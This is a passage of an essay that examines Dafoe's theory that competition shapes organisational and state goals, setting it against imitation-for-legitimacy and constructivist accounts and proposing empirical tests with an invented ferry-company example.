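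Most real industries have some of both. Suppose the first firm shrinks to a fifth of the industry and raises its spending to 55, while the other two grow to two fifths each. The average is again 55.

| What happens | New average | From change of shares | From change within firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm fails | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| First firm raises its spending to 55 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| First firm shrinks and raises its spending to 55 | 55 | 2 | 3 |

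The split in the last row depends partly on the choice of weights. The formula weights changes in share by the firms' old spending. If it weighted them by new spending instead, and weighted changes within firms by the old shares, the split would be 0 and 5. The total is the same either way, but anyone who reports such a split should say which weights they used.

The formula shows where a change happened but not why. The first firm may have raised its spending because it foresaw a price war, because it admired the other two, or because it had a new chief executive with strong opinions. The change may even have come from selection at a lower level, if the firm promoted the managers who chased market share and nobody changed their views. Finding large changes within firms therefore does not confirm Dafoe's theory.

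### Competition and the inside of a state

*Technological Change and the International System* tests one part of this on two centuries of data. States get most of their technology from abroad, and they adopted it faster when power was spread among many states than when it was concentrated in a few. The paper's explanation is that leaders who face more competition are more willing to support new technology because they want to avoid attack or coercion. This fits vicarious selection well, since the states act before anyone attacks them. But it concerns how fast states adopt useful means, and a state can buy railways out of fear without changing its goals.

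Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe go further in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), arguing that pressure from rivals, together with the available technology, shapes how states are organised internally as well as how they behave towards each other. "Anarchy" here means the absence of any authority above states. *Gradual Disempowerment* reports their conclusion that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing.

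Competition between states could help or harm citizens. A state that relies on mass armies and income tax has a competitive reason to keep its people healthy and educated, even if its rulers don't care about them. It would lose that reason if it could win wars and raise revenue without most of them. If so, some of citizens' welfare depends on their usefulness in competition between states, and a new technology could reduce that welfare without anyone intending it. The argument is strongest for services that clearly add to a state's power, such as schooling, and weaker for those like pensions, which cost a great deal and do little to help a state win wars.

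The sociologist Charles Tilly made the best-known earlier argument of this kind, that the cost of war drove European rulers to extract more from their subjects and to build stronger states to do so. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* disputes the mechanism, arguing that leaders always face rivals at home and so try to gather as many resources as they can, whether or not a foreign enemy threatens them. On this account, international competition speeds up centralisation only where states already have reasons to prefer ruling directly. It tends to produce larger, more centralised states in dense systems of states if independence is valuable, while in sparse systems it produces larger but looser empires.

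This matters for Dafoe's theory in two ways. If domestic rivalry alone makes rulers want more resources, then their desire for power isn't evidence that foreign competition caused it. If the same pressure centralises some states and decentralises others, then nobody can predict a state's structure from the intensity of competition alone.

### Where the theory is weaker

Dafoe accepts that the theory applies less well to the present than to most of the past. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of a French invasion doesn't shape its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition had declined a lot and that the world now shares much more of a common culture. He added that claims about falling behind an adversary are still very persuasive in domestic politics almost everywhere.

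That is true, but it supports his theory less than it seems to. Such a claim can persuade voters and ministers whether or not the danger is real. A belief about rivals can keep selecting policies after the competition that justified it has faded. The belief then explains the policy better than present competition does, although past competition may explain the belief.

Law limits economic competition in a different way, by setting many of its rules. A factory owner who refuses to employ children loses money if rivals employ them, but once the law forbids child labour, domestic rivals no longer have that advantage. A legislature can therefore change what competition rewards without making firms compete any less. Firms can change it too, and Levinthal notes that they try to influence standards bodies and the wider economic forces around them. Dafoe answers that selection has layers. Governments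 write the rules for firms but also compete with each other, and a country whose rules make it much poorer or weaker will come under pressure to change them. That pressure may be weak in a rich country at peace, which would leave its government more freedom to set the rules.

The most serious danger is that the theory can fit any outcome. A proponent can say that a state armed because competition forced it to, or that it disarmed because it was safe enough to do so. If a state disarms and nothing happens, the proponent can say that the threat may not have arrived yet. The word "adaptationism" comes from disputes among biologists over the same problem. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused colleagues of explaining every feature of an animal as an adaptation and, when one explanation failed, inventing another. Dafoe recognised the same danger in his own theory.

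Vicarious selection makes it harder to tell whether competition caused a change, because organisations can adapt without any of them visibly losing. Dafoe conceded in the interview that few historical cases are clear-cut. People absorb outside pressures until these feel like their own values, and they also admire foreign societies, often rich or powerful ones. A government that copied a strong neighbour's army out of admiration would leave much the same record as one that copied it out of fear.

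## The case for imitation as a search for acceptance

Governments may also copy each other to look like proper states. Sociologists developed this explanation mostly by studying firms, schools and hospitals. They argue that organisations grow alike because each needs the approval of funders, regulators, professionals and peers, who often can't tell how well it works and so judge it by how it looks. If they are right, some of the similarity that Dafoe attributes to competition comes from this need for approval.

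### How copying works

Imitation starts with a choice of whom to watch. Suppose the directors of a medium-sized bank want to survive the next financial crisis. They could learn from hundreds of banks, but they know perhaps a dozen: local rivals, former employers and the large banks they read about in the newspapers. They will never copy a small, well-run bank abroad, because they haven't heard of it.

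Next the directors have to decide what to copy, but as outsiders they mostly see another bank's most visible features. They notice that a bank which came through the last crisis had a chief risk officer, but not that its loan officers telephoned each other whenever a borrower looked shaky.

Judging success is harder still, because results are few and depend partly on luck. Suppose that the better of two armies wins 60 per cent of the wars between them. An observer with no earlier opinion who sees one war should be 60 per cent sure that the winner has the better army. If the same army wins three wars in a row, the observer should be 77 per cent sure. Prussia won three wars between 1864 and 1871, against Denmark, Austria and France, which is about as much evidence as a government ever gets. Even then, observers couldn't tell from the victories whether the cause was the general staff, the railways,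 the artillery or the generals.

Some of the original is then lost in copying. If a system has ten parts that work only together, and the copier gets each one right nine times out of ten, the chance of getting all ten right is about 35 per cent. Copying without understanding can still help. Public Finance Focus' *Development* (2012), an opinion piece on reform in poor countries, gives the example of Meiji Japan, which copied the Prussian army for its reputation and benefited from doing so.

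Organisations also copy each other for different reasons, which can't be seen in the result. For example, four banks might each appoint a chief risk officer. The first does so because a bank that had one made smaller losses. The second does so because its directors have seen that all the respected banks have one, and investors have started asking about it. The third has a new finance director, who trained when the standard teaching was that a sound bank has a risk officer. The fourth does so because its regulator ordered it to. Only the first bank considered whether having a risk officer reduces losses.

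The difference would show if risk officers turned out to be useless. The first bank would abolish the post. The second would keep it until the respected banks dropped theirs, the third until the profession changed its mind, and the fourth until the regulator changed the rule.

### DiMaggio and Powell's account

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave this kind of explanation its standard form in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), where they asked what makes organisations so similar. The title refers to Max Weber's warning, at the start of the twentieth century, that bureaucracy controlled people so efficiently that they might never escape it. Weber thought that competition between firms and between states had done much to spread bureaucracy. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that competition had mattered earlier, but argued that the state and the professions had since replaced it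 as the main force.

They were writing about organisational fields. A field is a set of organisations that people recognise as one area of life, such as American hospitals together with their suppliers, patients, insurers and regulators. They argued that once a field has formed, managers who sensibly try to change their organisations paradoxically make them more alike.

DiMaggio and Powell described three processes that lead to this. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from anyone an organisation depends on, such as a funder who insists on a certain kind of accounts. In mimetic copying, managers who don't know what works model their organisation on one that seems successful or legitimate. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people who have the same training, read the same journals and move between the same employers tend to see the same arrangements as obviously correct.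 The first two banks above both count as mimetic, so the category doesn't separate copying results from copying reputation, which is the distinction that matters most for a test of Dafoe's theory.

One of their examples was a public television station that reorganised itself into divisions on the advice of consultants. Its executives doubted that the new structure, which duplicated some services, was more efficient. But they believed it would impress the companies they dealt with by showing that the station was becoming more businesslike.

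DiMaggio and Powell claimed that copying can go on without any evidence that it makes organisations better, though they did not claim that it makes them worse. Where it does help, they thought, this is often because others reward similarity. An organisation that looks like its peers finds it easier to do business with them, hire staff and qualify for grants. Boxenbaum's review of this literature, *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling*, describes the beliefs behind such copying as "rationalized myths", solutions that people have come to regard as proper. An organisation may also adopt the proper structure on paper and carry on working as before, which sociologists call decoupling.

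The theory predicts that organisations will copy more when they depend heavily on others, when their goals are vague and when nobody can say which methods lead to success. A bakery's owner learns every day how well the bread sells and so has less need to look at what respectable bakeries do, whereas an army at peace may wait forty years to find out whether its methods work. Military organisations are therefore a promising place to look for copying done to win approval, although Dafoe also expects competition to be most severe among them.

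In 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested a related idea on American cities' adoption of civil service rules between about 1880 and 1935. A city's own characteristics, such as its size and its share of immigrants, predicted adoption fairly well among early adopters but poorly among later ones. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the first cities had a use for the rules, and that later ones adopted them because people had come to expect them of a properly run city. But the early cities may also have shown that the rules were useful almost anywhere, in which case the later ones adopted them because they had worked elsewhere.

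That ambiguity affects much of this research. Legitimacy is hard to observe, so researchers are tempted to infer it whenever they can't find a practical reason for a change, though they may have missed one. The choice of cases matters too. Beckert (2010) points out that this school has concentrated on why organisations grow alike, with less attention to why they diverge. A researcher who studies only practices that spread will miss the fashions that most organisations ignored.

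### How territorial states replaced their rivals

States have no regulator above them, but they have peers who can refuse to deal with them. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argued that such refusals are part of why Europe consists of states. In about 1300, there were three promising ways to organise politics around growing long-distance trade. One was the territorial state, such as France, with a single highest authority inside fixed borders. Another was the city-state, such as Venice, which ruled a number of subject towns. The third was the league of cities, above all the Hansa, an alliance of mainly north German trading towns with no fixed borders and no clear ruler.

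The territorial states were not obviously the strongest. In the mid-fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland had 60 per cent more revenue than France and more than twice as much as England. By some estimates Genoa could raise 40,000 soldiers in 1295, while the French standing army after the Hundred Years War had about 14,000. Population also explains little, since the Dutch Republic, a leading power of the seventeenth century, had about as many people as Venice.

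Spruyt's explanation begins with internal control. A king could gradually impose a single coinage, set of measures and court system, which made trade cheaper and raised the revenue available for war. The Hansa could not stop a member town from making its own bargain with England. Venice kept its subject towns under garrison and held back mainland industries that might compete with its own.

The Hansa's looseness also made it a poor treaty partner. When England complained of piracy by Hanseatic towns, the league replied that it had no control over them. Outsiders often couldn't find out which towns were members. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the league but admitted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as separate cities, though each was much weaker than the league. Spruyt infers that the princes objected to the league's form, and he has a good case, since a decision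 based on power alone would have favoured the league. He concedes that the Hansa would have been difficult to exclude in its prime.

Once the advantages of territorial rule were visible, others moved towards it. German princes copied the administration and law of territorial states. Some towns left the league for a prince's protection, while others presented themselves as independent states. Reformers in the Italian city-states later looked to Frederick the Great of Prussia and Catherine the Great of Russia as models. Spruyt, citing DiMaggio and Powell, says that people copied to reduce uncertainty and gain legitimacy. But a prince who copied a king's tax offices gained revenue as well as respect, and Spruyt's history doesn't establish which the prince wanted.

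Recognition worked as a selection environment in this case. A political body that other rulers refused to deal with lost its treaties and trading privileges, and eventually its members. A town that anticipated this refusal and restyled itself as a state before it came was practising vicarious selection. A search for acceptance can therefore also be an adaptation to competition. The two differ when those who grant acceptance reward a form that does nothing for wealth or military strength. At Westphalia, the other rulers had a practical reason for their preference, because a treaty with a body that can't bind its members is worth little.

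### The evidence from very small states

Tuvalu, a group of Pacific islands with about 11,000 people, has a parliament, a prime minister, a police force, a flag and a seat at the United Nations. It has no army, and no army it could afford would stop a serious invader. In *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015), the political scientist J. C. Sharman uses such countries to argue that selection by war can't explain why states are alike, since the likeness extends to countries that couldn't fight a war. If war eliminates states that are badly organised for it, the smallest should have disappeared first, or survived only by some unusual arrangement. Instead, they have survived and grown in number, and in outline they look much like large states.

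Sharman prefers the sociological explanation, in which a country has ministries and a foreign service because that is what the world recognises as a country. Small states also rely on other countries for functions they can't perform themselves. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868, and Switzerland has represented it abroad in many places since 1919. The very small European states also existed when conquest was common, and San Marino, which Italy surrounds, has outlived Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union.

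The numbers on state death support part of this. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. According to a Hebrew-language essay by Linda Kinstler (2026), Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, of which 66 died, most of them violently. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) reports that one state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point.

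With roughly 65 states in existence, one death every three years is a risk of about 0.5 per cent a year for each. That was large enough to matter to the people concerned, because it gave a state nearly a one in four chance of dying within 50 years. At the same rate, about one of today's 195 or so states would die each year.

But state deaths change what states are like only slowly. Suppose that half of all states have badly organised armies, and that these states are three times as likely to die as the rest, with a risk of 0.75 per cent a year against 0.25 per cent. The well-organised half will make up about 54 per cent of the survivors after 30 years and 66 per cent after 130. Even under these generous assumptions, deaths alone could hardly produce a worldwide change in military organisation within one generation.

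*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) finds that buffer states, those between two rivals, were most at risk, and that a state's power was only weakly related to its survival. Poland disappeared from the map in 1795 after Austria, Prussia and Russia had divided it. A better army might have helped, but much of Poland's trouble was its location, which no reform could change.

Many of the states that died were also later restored, as Poland was. Sharman counted only 15 permanent deaths among 50 violent ones. Fazal estimates that about half of the states returned, compared with 70% in Sharman's count. On either count, conquest permanently removed far fewer forms of government than the number of deaths suggests.

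Since 1945 violent state death has almost stopped. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but soon lost it. Fazal also counts some occupations that left borders unchanged, including the American ones in Afghanistan and Iraq. She attributes the decline mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter, but also to nuclear weapons and the growth of trade. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, also judge the legal ban remarkably effective, though they ask whether it will last.

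These counts cover only states that other states recognised. The data Fazal started from left out indigenous nations, and she notes that including them would show many more deaths in North America and Australia. In India, Britain signed treaties with states such as Punjab but never opened embassies there, and later conquered them. If the polities that looked least like European states were both the least likely to be counted and the most likely to die, then elimination did more to make the world's governments alike than the figures show, through the denial of recognition as well as through force.

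In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) fills part of the gap by adding what he calls territorial contenders, which control land and people but lack diplomatic recognition. Even in this much larger population, he found that stronger states were no less likely to die and that victory in conflict was not associated with longer survival. These findings are a problem for any theory in which war eliminates weaker states.

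### Could rare deaths mean good anticipation?

A defender of Dafoe can answer that few states died because most adapted in time. Strength would then have little connection with survival, because endangered states would have built up their strength or found an ally. Finland and Sweden, for example, joined NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, although Russia had attacked neither.

This is a reasonable answer for states of medium size and above. Fazal's and Lemke's findings show that elimination is weak, and Dafoe's theory was never meant to rely on elimination alone. But the answer doesn't work for Tuvalu, which couldn't have saved itself by adapting. Tuvalu is safe because other countries show restraint, and that restraint doesn't depend on how it organises its ministries.

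A better answer for the smallest states is that they inherited their form. Britain governed Tuvalu until 1978, and Tuvalu's constitution followed British practice. War may have shaped the British state over several centuries, and colonial officials and their successors then reproduced its form in places that faced no threat of war. On this account, the smallest states imitated a form that competition had produced. Sharman's argument refutes the claim that competition keeps each state in its present form, but it leaves open where that form came from.

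The history after 1945 fits this mixture. If fear of conquest were the main reason for having an effective state, governments should have let theirs decay once conquest became rare, and some did. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's argument that secure borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend those borders. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, didn't need a strong army to keep his borders, and used the state to enrich himself. Without the threat of conquest, Zaire's state lost much of its capacity, as Dafoe would expect, but it kept the outward form of ministries, embassies and generals, as the sociologists would expect.

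### European armies in South America

Between 1885 and 1920 several South American states rebuilt their armies on European models. João Resende-Santos, a political scientist who works in Waltz's tradition, studied Chile, Argentina and Brazil in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007). He argued that the level of outside threat determined when and how thoroughly each state copied, and that victory in war determined which army it chose. If he is right, copying a powerful model is a form of anticipation, because the government is using other countries' wars to forecast its own.

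Chile went first. It had beaten Peru and Bolivia in a war that ended in 1883 and taken land from both, but it still had a border dispute with the much larger Argentina. In 1885 it hired Emil Körner, a German captain who had fought against France, and he helped to found a war academy the next year. More German instructors followed in the 1890s, and Chile introduced conscription in 1900. Chile had won its last war and had no reason to be dissatisfied with its recent results, so it was probably thinking about the next war.

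Argentina followed as its dispute with Chile came close to war. It opened a war college with German instructors in 1900 and brought in conscription in 1901. Brazil, bigger and less exposed, moved more slowly. It sent some officers to train in Germany before the First World War and passed a conscription law in 1908, but held no draft until 1916. Resende-Santos's theory predicts this order of Chile, then Argentina, then Brazil. It also predicts the choice of Germany, which had won its wars, as the model for armies, and of Britain, which had the strongest fleet, as the model for Chile's navy.

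Other facts fit less well. Peru, which had good reason to fear Chile, hired French officers in 1896, a generation after France's defeat. Peru may have wanted a different model because Germans were training its enemy, or its leaders may have admired France. Ecuador and Colombia learned the German system from Chilean officers. Germany's influence also continued after its defeat in 1918. Argentina had a German general as an adviser in the 1920s, when its own officers had already spent two decades learning German methods. This looks like the effect of DiMaggio and Powell's professional norms, although an officer who favoured those methods could have argued that the defeat didn't discredit them, because Germany lost to a much larger coalition.

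Brazil, by contrast, took on a French mission after the war, apparently following the winner. But the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to send military missions abroad, so Brazil could not easily have made an official arrangement with Germany even if it had wanted to. Commerce also complicates all of these cases, because German instructors tended to recommend German guns, and arms makers such as Krupp had good reason to encourage the missions.

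Threat explains the timing in the three main cases better than a wish for acceptance does, because Brazil wanted to look modern at least as much as its neighbours did. Still, three countries in one region are a small sample, and each was watching the other two. Argentina may have reformed because Chile was a danger, or because its neighbours now had a German-style army and it did not. The two explanations are more evenly matched on the choice of model, since in 1885 the German army was both the most successful and the most admired.

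### Telling the two kinds of copying apart

If states copy in anticipation of danger, they should copy more when the threat is greater. A researcher would have to measure the threat separately, for instance from border incidents or secret estimates written before the reform, because the reform itself doesn't prove that the government was afraid. If states in little danger copy just as quickly and fully as endangered ones, threat isn't the cause. If endangered states copy more quickly or fully, the result would be harder to interpret, since a frightened government also needs allies and loans, and may copy a great power's army partly to please that power.

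It is easiest to tell whether governments copy results or prestige when an admired army loses or an obscure one wins. Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and no South American government sent for Ethiopian instructors. This is only weak evidence that governments copy prestige, because a single battle shows much less than Prussia's three wars and the Ethiopians far outnumbered the Italians. Defeats are better evidence, because a government that cares about results should look elsewhere within a few years of a clear failure, whereas one that cares about prestige should stay for as long as its peers do.

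Of the evidence that organisations imitate to gain acceptance, the copying of useless features is the easiest to misread and the most tempting to use. Chile's army adopted the spiked helmet and the Prussian parade step along with the war academy, and its cadets still parade in both. A helmet spike doesn't help win wars, but a copier who doesn't know which parts of a system matter may sensibly take all of them, especially those that are easy to copy. Public Finance Focus argues that people hardly ever have good evidence of exactly why an institution works.

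Watching a government over time helps here, because one that copied everything out of ignorance should drop expensive features as it learns that they don't help. It is also useful to compare what outsiders can see with what they can't. Foreign visitors notice uniforms, parades and the name of a general staff, but seldom whether the reserves have trained this year, whether the maps are accurate or how much ammunition is in store, all of which would matter in an invasion. When money is short, a government preparing for war still has to pay for these hidden parts, while one that mainly wants respect can cut them before it cuts the parades.

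## The case for beliefs and choices, and how to test it against competition

Competition and the need for approval both act on an organisation from outside. Social constructivists instead start with the people who made a decision, and ask what they believed, what they wanted and how they got their way. They hold that most technologies and goals could have turned out differently, and that histories make the outcome look inevitable by leaving out the people who wanted something else.

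### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argue that the bicycle developed along a single line only in hindsight. The usual history runs from the boneshaker of the 1860s to the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, and then to the modern machine with two equal wheels and a chain. Cyclists of the time saw several very different designs as serious rivals, including the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885), all attempts to make the penny-farthing safer. Later histories treat these as curiosities, although manufacturers produced some of them commercially. Lawson's Bicyclette, which the same histories treat as a step towards the modern bicycle, failed commercially. Pinch and Bijker call this "retrospective distortion".

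Their own account also uses variation and selection, but groups of people who want different things do the selecting. A design has a problem only if some group sees one. In 1885 a magazine told a young woman that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some people objected to all bicycles, and one clergyman who cycled complained that villagers threw stones at him and pushed sticks into his wheels.

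Groups can also accept the same design for different reasons. *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes on the theory, gives the example of John Dunlop's air-filled tyre. Few people liked it at first, because it was ugly and hard to engineer. Dunlop saw it as the best cure for vibration, which didn't bother racing cyclists, but they accepted it because it was faster. Constructivists can fairly claim this case, since the tyre succeeded by solving a problem its inventor hadn't been working on. But competition also played a direct part, because the racers changed their minds in order to win.

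Yet people also decide what counts as winning. In 1933 a French cyclist named Francis Faure broke the record for the distance ridden in an hour. He rode a recumbent, a low bicycle whose rider leans back with his feet in front. The next year the sport's governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale, redefined a racing bicycle in a way that excluded recumbents. Cyclists competed as hard as before, on upright bicycles, but a committee had decided what the competition would favour. This argument is probably the constructivists' best reply to Dafoe about markets, because laws and standards shape every market, but it works less well for war, which has no governing body.

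Constructivists also cite the records as evidence. Earlier writers such as Lewis Mumford had described "the Machine" as a force that drove society. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe recalled a later generation's reply that anyone who studies the decisions closely sees people with ideas and interests, and no machine. Competition won't be visible in such a study either.

But competition could still be the main cause. Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, describes the historian George Basalla's theory that economic and military demands help determine which artefacts last. In Basalla's account, these demands affect artefacts only through people's conscious choices.

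Critics within the field have a different complaint. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, note that researchers find the relevant groups by asking participants who mattered, which can miss anyone whom the others shut out. They add that constructivists report that groups reached agreement but don't explain why some groups prevailed. They want to include social structures, meaning rules that give some people more resources and opportunities than others. Patents, for example, strengthened Edison's company in the dispute over electric lighting. Such structures needn't involve competition for survival, so showing that constructivism neglects them does little to support Dafoe.

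### Necessity as an excuse

Constructivists also have a moral objection. A manager who says "we have no choice" presents her own decision as a fact about the world. Dotson (2015) describes the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism as well recognised, because citizens who believe a technology is unavoidable have little reason to debate it. Critics now make the same objection to talk of an AI race.

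Belief in necessity can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose ten fishing companies share a bay, and each would stay in port for the breeding season if it expected at least seven of the other nine to do so. If they all expect this, none of them fishes. If a trade paper convinces the same companies, facing the same rivalry, that most will go out, they all fish.

Dafoe answers that people who want to change the course of events should know where the system will counteract their efforts, so that they don't waste them there. Persuading one captain to stay in port achieves little if the others catch the fish he left. A closed season that binds everyone would achieve more, and campaigners are more likely to demand one if they understand why persuasion fails.

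Neither argument settles whether a particular plea of necessity is true. A plea can be convenient for the person making it and still be correct. One useful check is how she responds to an enforceable rule that would also bind her rivals. If she really regrets what competition makes her do, she should welcome the rule, at least if it burdens her no more than it burdens them. If she lobbies against such a rule, she probably wanted to act that way anyway.

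### Patterns that close study misses

In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa surveyed writing on technology and social change. Scholars who studied long periods and whole societies tended to find that machines shaped history, while those who studied particular firms and workshops tended to find people making choices. Some constructivists think the findings differ because scholars who work far from the documents can easily imagine forces that aren't there. Dafoe thinks both groups may be right, each at its own scale. Misa's survey fits either explanation, and it would also fit a third, that scholars choose a scale that suits what they already believe.

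Some patterns can exist only at a large scale. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues reported an experiment in which 22 cars drove around a circular track 230 metres long. The drivers were trying to keep a steady 30 kilometres per hour, and nothing blocked the road. A cluster of stopped cars formed anyway and moved backwards around the circle, as cars left at the front and others arrived behind. Each driver could truthfully have said he braked because the car ahead did, but an interviewer who stopped there would have missed the main cause, which was too many cars for the length of road.

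This shows that people can produce a pattern that none of them intends or mentions. But a researcher can remove half the cars and see whether the jam disappears, while nobody can rerun the nineteenth century with half as many rival states. The interviews would still be useful, because they would show drivers reacting to each other. If competition works through forecasts, the archives should likewise show people reacting to rivals. A historian who searched good records of a decision and found no such reactions would have evidence against Dafoe.

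Dafoe's comparison with the Moon and the tides rests on a different kind of evidence, because his imaginary observer has travelled all over the world and found the same pattern everywhere. Galileo scolded Johannes Kepler for believing that the Moon influenced the tides, and Kepler was right. But the comparison assumes that history contains a pattern nearly as regular as the tides, which is part of what constructivists dispute. It also assumes that the cause of the pattern doesn't depend on what people believe about it.

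For decades the number of transistors that manufacturers could fit on a chip grew at a steady exponential rate, a trend known as Moore's law. Dafoe cites it among the trends that seem too regular to be just the sum of what people were trying to do. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that it was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers invested to keep up with the trend, each expecting its rivals to do the same. If he is right, competition gave chip makers a reason to hurry, but a shared belief determined how fast they moved, and a different belief might have produced a different but equally smooth curve.

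### How a structural cause explains

The biologist Ernst Mayr asked in 1961 why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had begun flying south on the night of 25 August. Part of the answer was that shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and a mass of cold air had arrived. Mayr called these proximate causes. The other part was that warblers eat insects and would starve if they stayed for the winter, so over many generations selection had favoured birds that left in time. Mayr called this the ultimate cause. Both answers can be true, because the first explains why the bird left that night and the second explains why there are warblers that migrate.

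The proximal and structural causes of a decision are related in a similar way, except that people, unlike warblers, can find out about the structural cause and try to change it. Calling competition the structural cause of a goal is a claim about what other possible leaders would have chosen. Suppose ten people could plausibly have run a firm. In a fiercely competitive market, nine of them would have made growth its main goal, and in a protected market, three would have. The actual leader in the competitive market chose growth because she was ambitious, but because of the competition, a different leader would probably have chosen it too.

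Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, develops this kind of explanation. He distinguishes why a pattern arose from why it is resilient, meaning it would survive various disturbances. He pictures a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, so they don't explain its path, but they do explain why a gust of wind wouldn't have changed that path for long.

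Pettit calls the social version of this "virtual selection". A firm's founder may love growth for its own sake and never think about rivals. If she lost interest, the firm would start to lose money, and its creditors would install someone who cared about growth. Selection has not acted on this firm, but it would if the goal weakened. Virtual selection doesn't require anyone to forecast, whereas in vicarious selection somebody uses a forecast to choose.

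Pettit uses the same idea to defend economics against the complaint that people are less selfish than economists assume. In ordinary life people appeal to friendship, fairness and past promises, and ethnographers would not take seriously a colleague who ignored such talk. Self-interest can still make behaviour resilient if people start to consider their own interests once being kind means giving up a lot. Similarly, a government may think about its rivals only when it begins to fall behind.

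Virtual selection is easy to assert because it leaves no trace as long as the goal stays in place. To support it, a researcher would have to find similar firms where the goal lapsed and show that something restored it or ruined the firm. Virtual selection also doesn't explain how the firm first got its goal.

### Elster's objection

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, objected to explaining a practice by its benefits. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), his main targets were Marxists who explained institutions by showing that they served the interests of capitalists. Other social scientists have reasoned the same way, and Pettit's examples include the claims that religious rituals exist because they hold a society together, and that unequal rewards exist because they get people to take indispensable but unattractive jobs. A practice can have such an effect without existing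 because of it. In biology, natural selection links a trait's effects to its existence, but in most social cases nobody has shown what provides that link. Pettit compares the missing mechanism to an empty black box. He mentions one exception, the market selection of firms that Alchian described.

A conscious forecast supplies a causal mechanism. If directors expect a rival to ruin them and change their firm's goal for that reason, the expected benefit is in their minds before they act. This is an ordinary explanation by intention, which Elster accepted. It also explains how a defeat that never happened could have an effect, since the directors acted on their expectation of it. And it satisfies methodological individualism, a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces to Max Weber. Under this rule, an explanation of a social phenomenon must show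 how it results from what individuals do, think and want.

The forecast itself still needs explaining. Directors may fear a rival because they have seen its order book, or because a consultant who sells reorganisations has frightened them. In the second case, the consultant's influence explains the new goal better than competition does, and the constructivists are closer to the truth.

The answer also doesn't cover people who pursue growth or national power without forecasting anything. Dafoe grants that an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness could equally explain their behaviour, and calls this a methodological challenge. To account for these people, his theory needs another mechanism that a researcher can check, such as promotion rules that reward one kind of manager.

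### Four tests

Competition and choice lead to different expectations about what happens when one of them changes.

| Test | If competition explains the goal | If beliefs and choices explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the leader and keep the competition | The goal usually stays | The goal often changes |
| Change the competition and keep the leader | The goal weakens or strengthens too | The goal stays |
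| Check whether the goal came before the rival | It appeared once people could foresee the rival | It appeared earlier, for other reasons |
| Check whether those who refused lost | Most of them lost business, land or independence | Many did as well as the others |

Kelda Line, an invented ferry company, started in 1970 to give a group of islands year-round service. Its stated goal is now to carry more passengers than any other company in the strait. Its directors say that a rival, Norfast, leaves them no choice.

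Kelda has had three chief executives since Norfast began sailing in 2001, and all three have put passenger numbers first. If half of the plausible candidates would have done so even without a rival, the chance of getting three in a row is one in eight, so this is modest evidence for competition. The evidence is weaker if the same chairman hired all three, because he may have picked people who shared his tastes. Changes of leader are most informative when they have nothing to do with policy. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who had died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain, mainly in autocracies. So individuals can matter a good deal even in states that face rivals, at least where few people can overrule them. However, a new leader may change a country's results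 without changing its goals.

In 2012 the government gave Kelda the sole right to sail the northern routes for ten years, while Norfast kept competing with it in the south. Within three years Kelda's spending on discounts and advertising fell from 12 per cent of fares to 4 per cent in the north, but stayed at 12 per cent in the south. Because both regions had the same fuel prices and the same chief executive, the lack of a rival is the most likely reason for the fall.

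But discounts are only a means of getting passengers. How Kelda spends the money it saves is better evidence of its goal. If it adds the winter sailings that the islanders have been asking for, it was pursuing passenger numbers to stay in business. If it buys a bus company on the mainland, it wants growth for its own sake, like the monks who build a second brewery. Competition may still have given it that desire years earlier.

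The board's minutes first mention the goal in 1997, four years before Norfast's first sailing. Vicarious selection would produce this order of events, so it doesn't count against competition. The relevant date is when the directors could first have expected a rival. The goal followed a forecast if parliament was already debating a bill to open the strait and the minutes show that the directors discussed it, but not if the minutes record only that the founder wanted a bigger fleet than his brother's. A forecast that first appears in the directors' memoirs is much weaker evidence.

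Finally, eight other small ferry companies on the same coast faced Norfast or a similar rival. Counting Kelda, five of the nine put passenger numbers first, and four of those five were still independent ten years later, compared with one of the four that refused. This difference isn't decisive, because one at least as large in the same direction would turn up about one time in six even if the choice of goal had no effect. The companies that refused may also have already been too short of money to afford a price war. And if every company had adopted the goal, whether because they all foresaw the danger or because they all followed a fashion, there would be no refusers to compare them with.

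Conflicting results can be informative. If every new chief executive kept the goal but companies that refused it did well, competition would be a poor explanation. The chief executives might all have learned at the same business schools that market share comes first. In that case, ferry companies with no rivals would probably have adopted the goal at about the same time.

### Just-so stories

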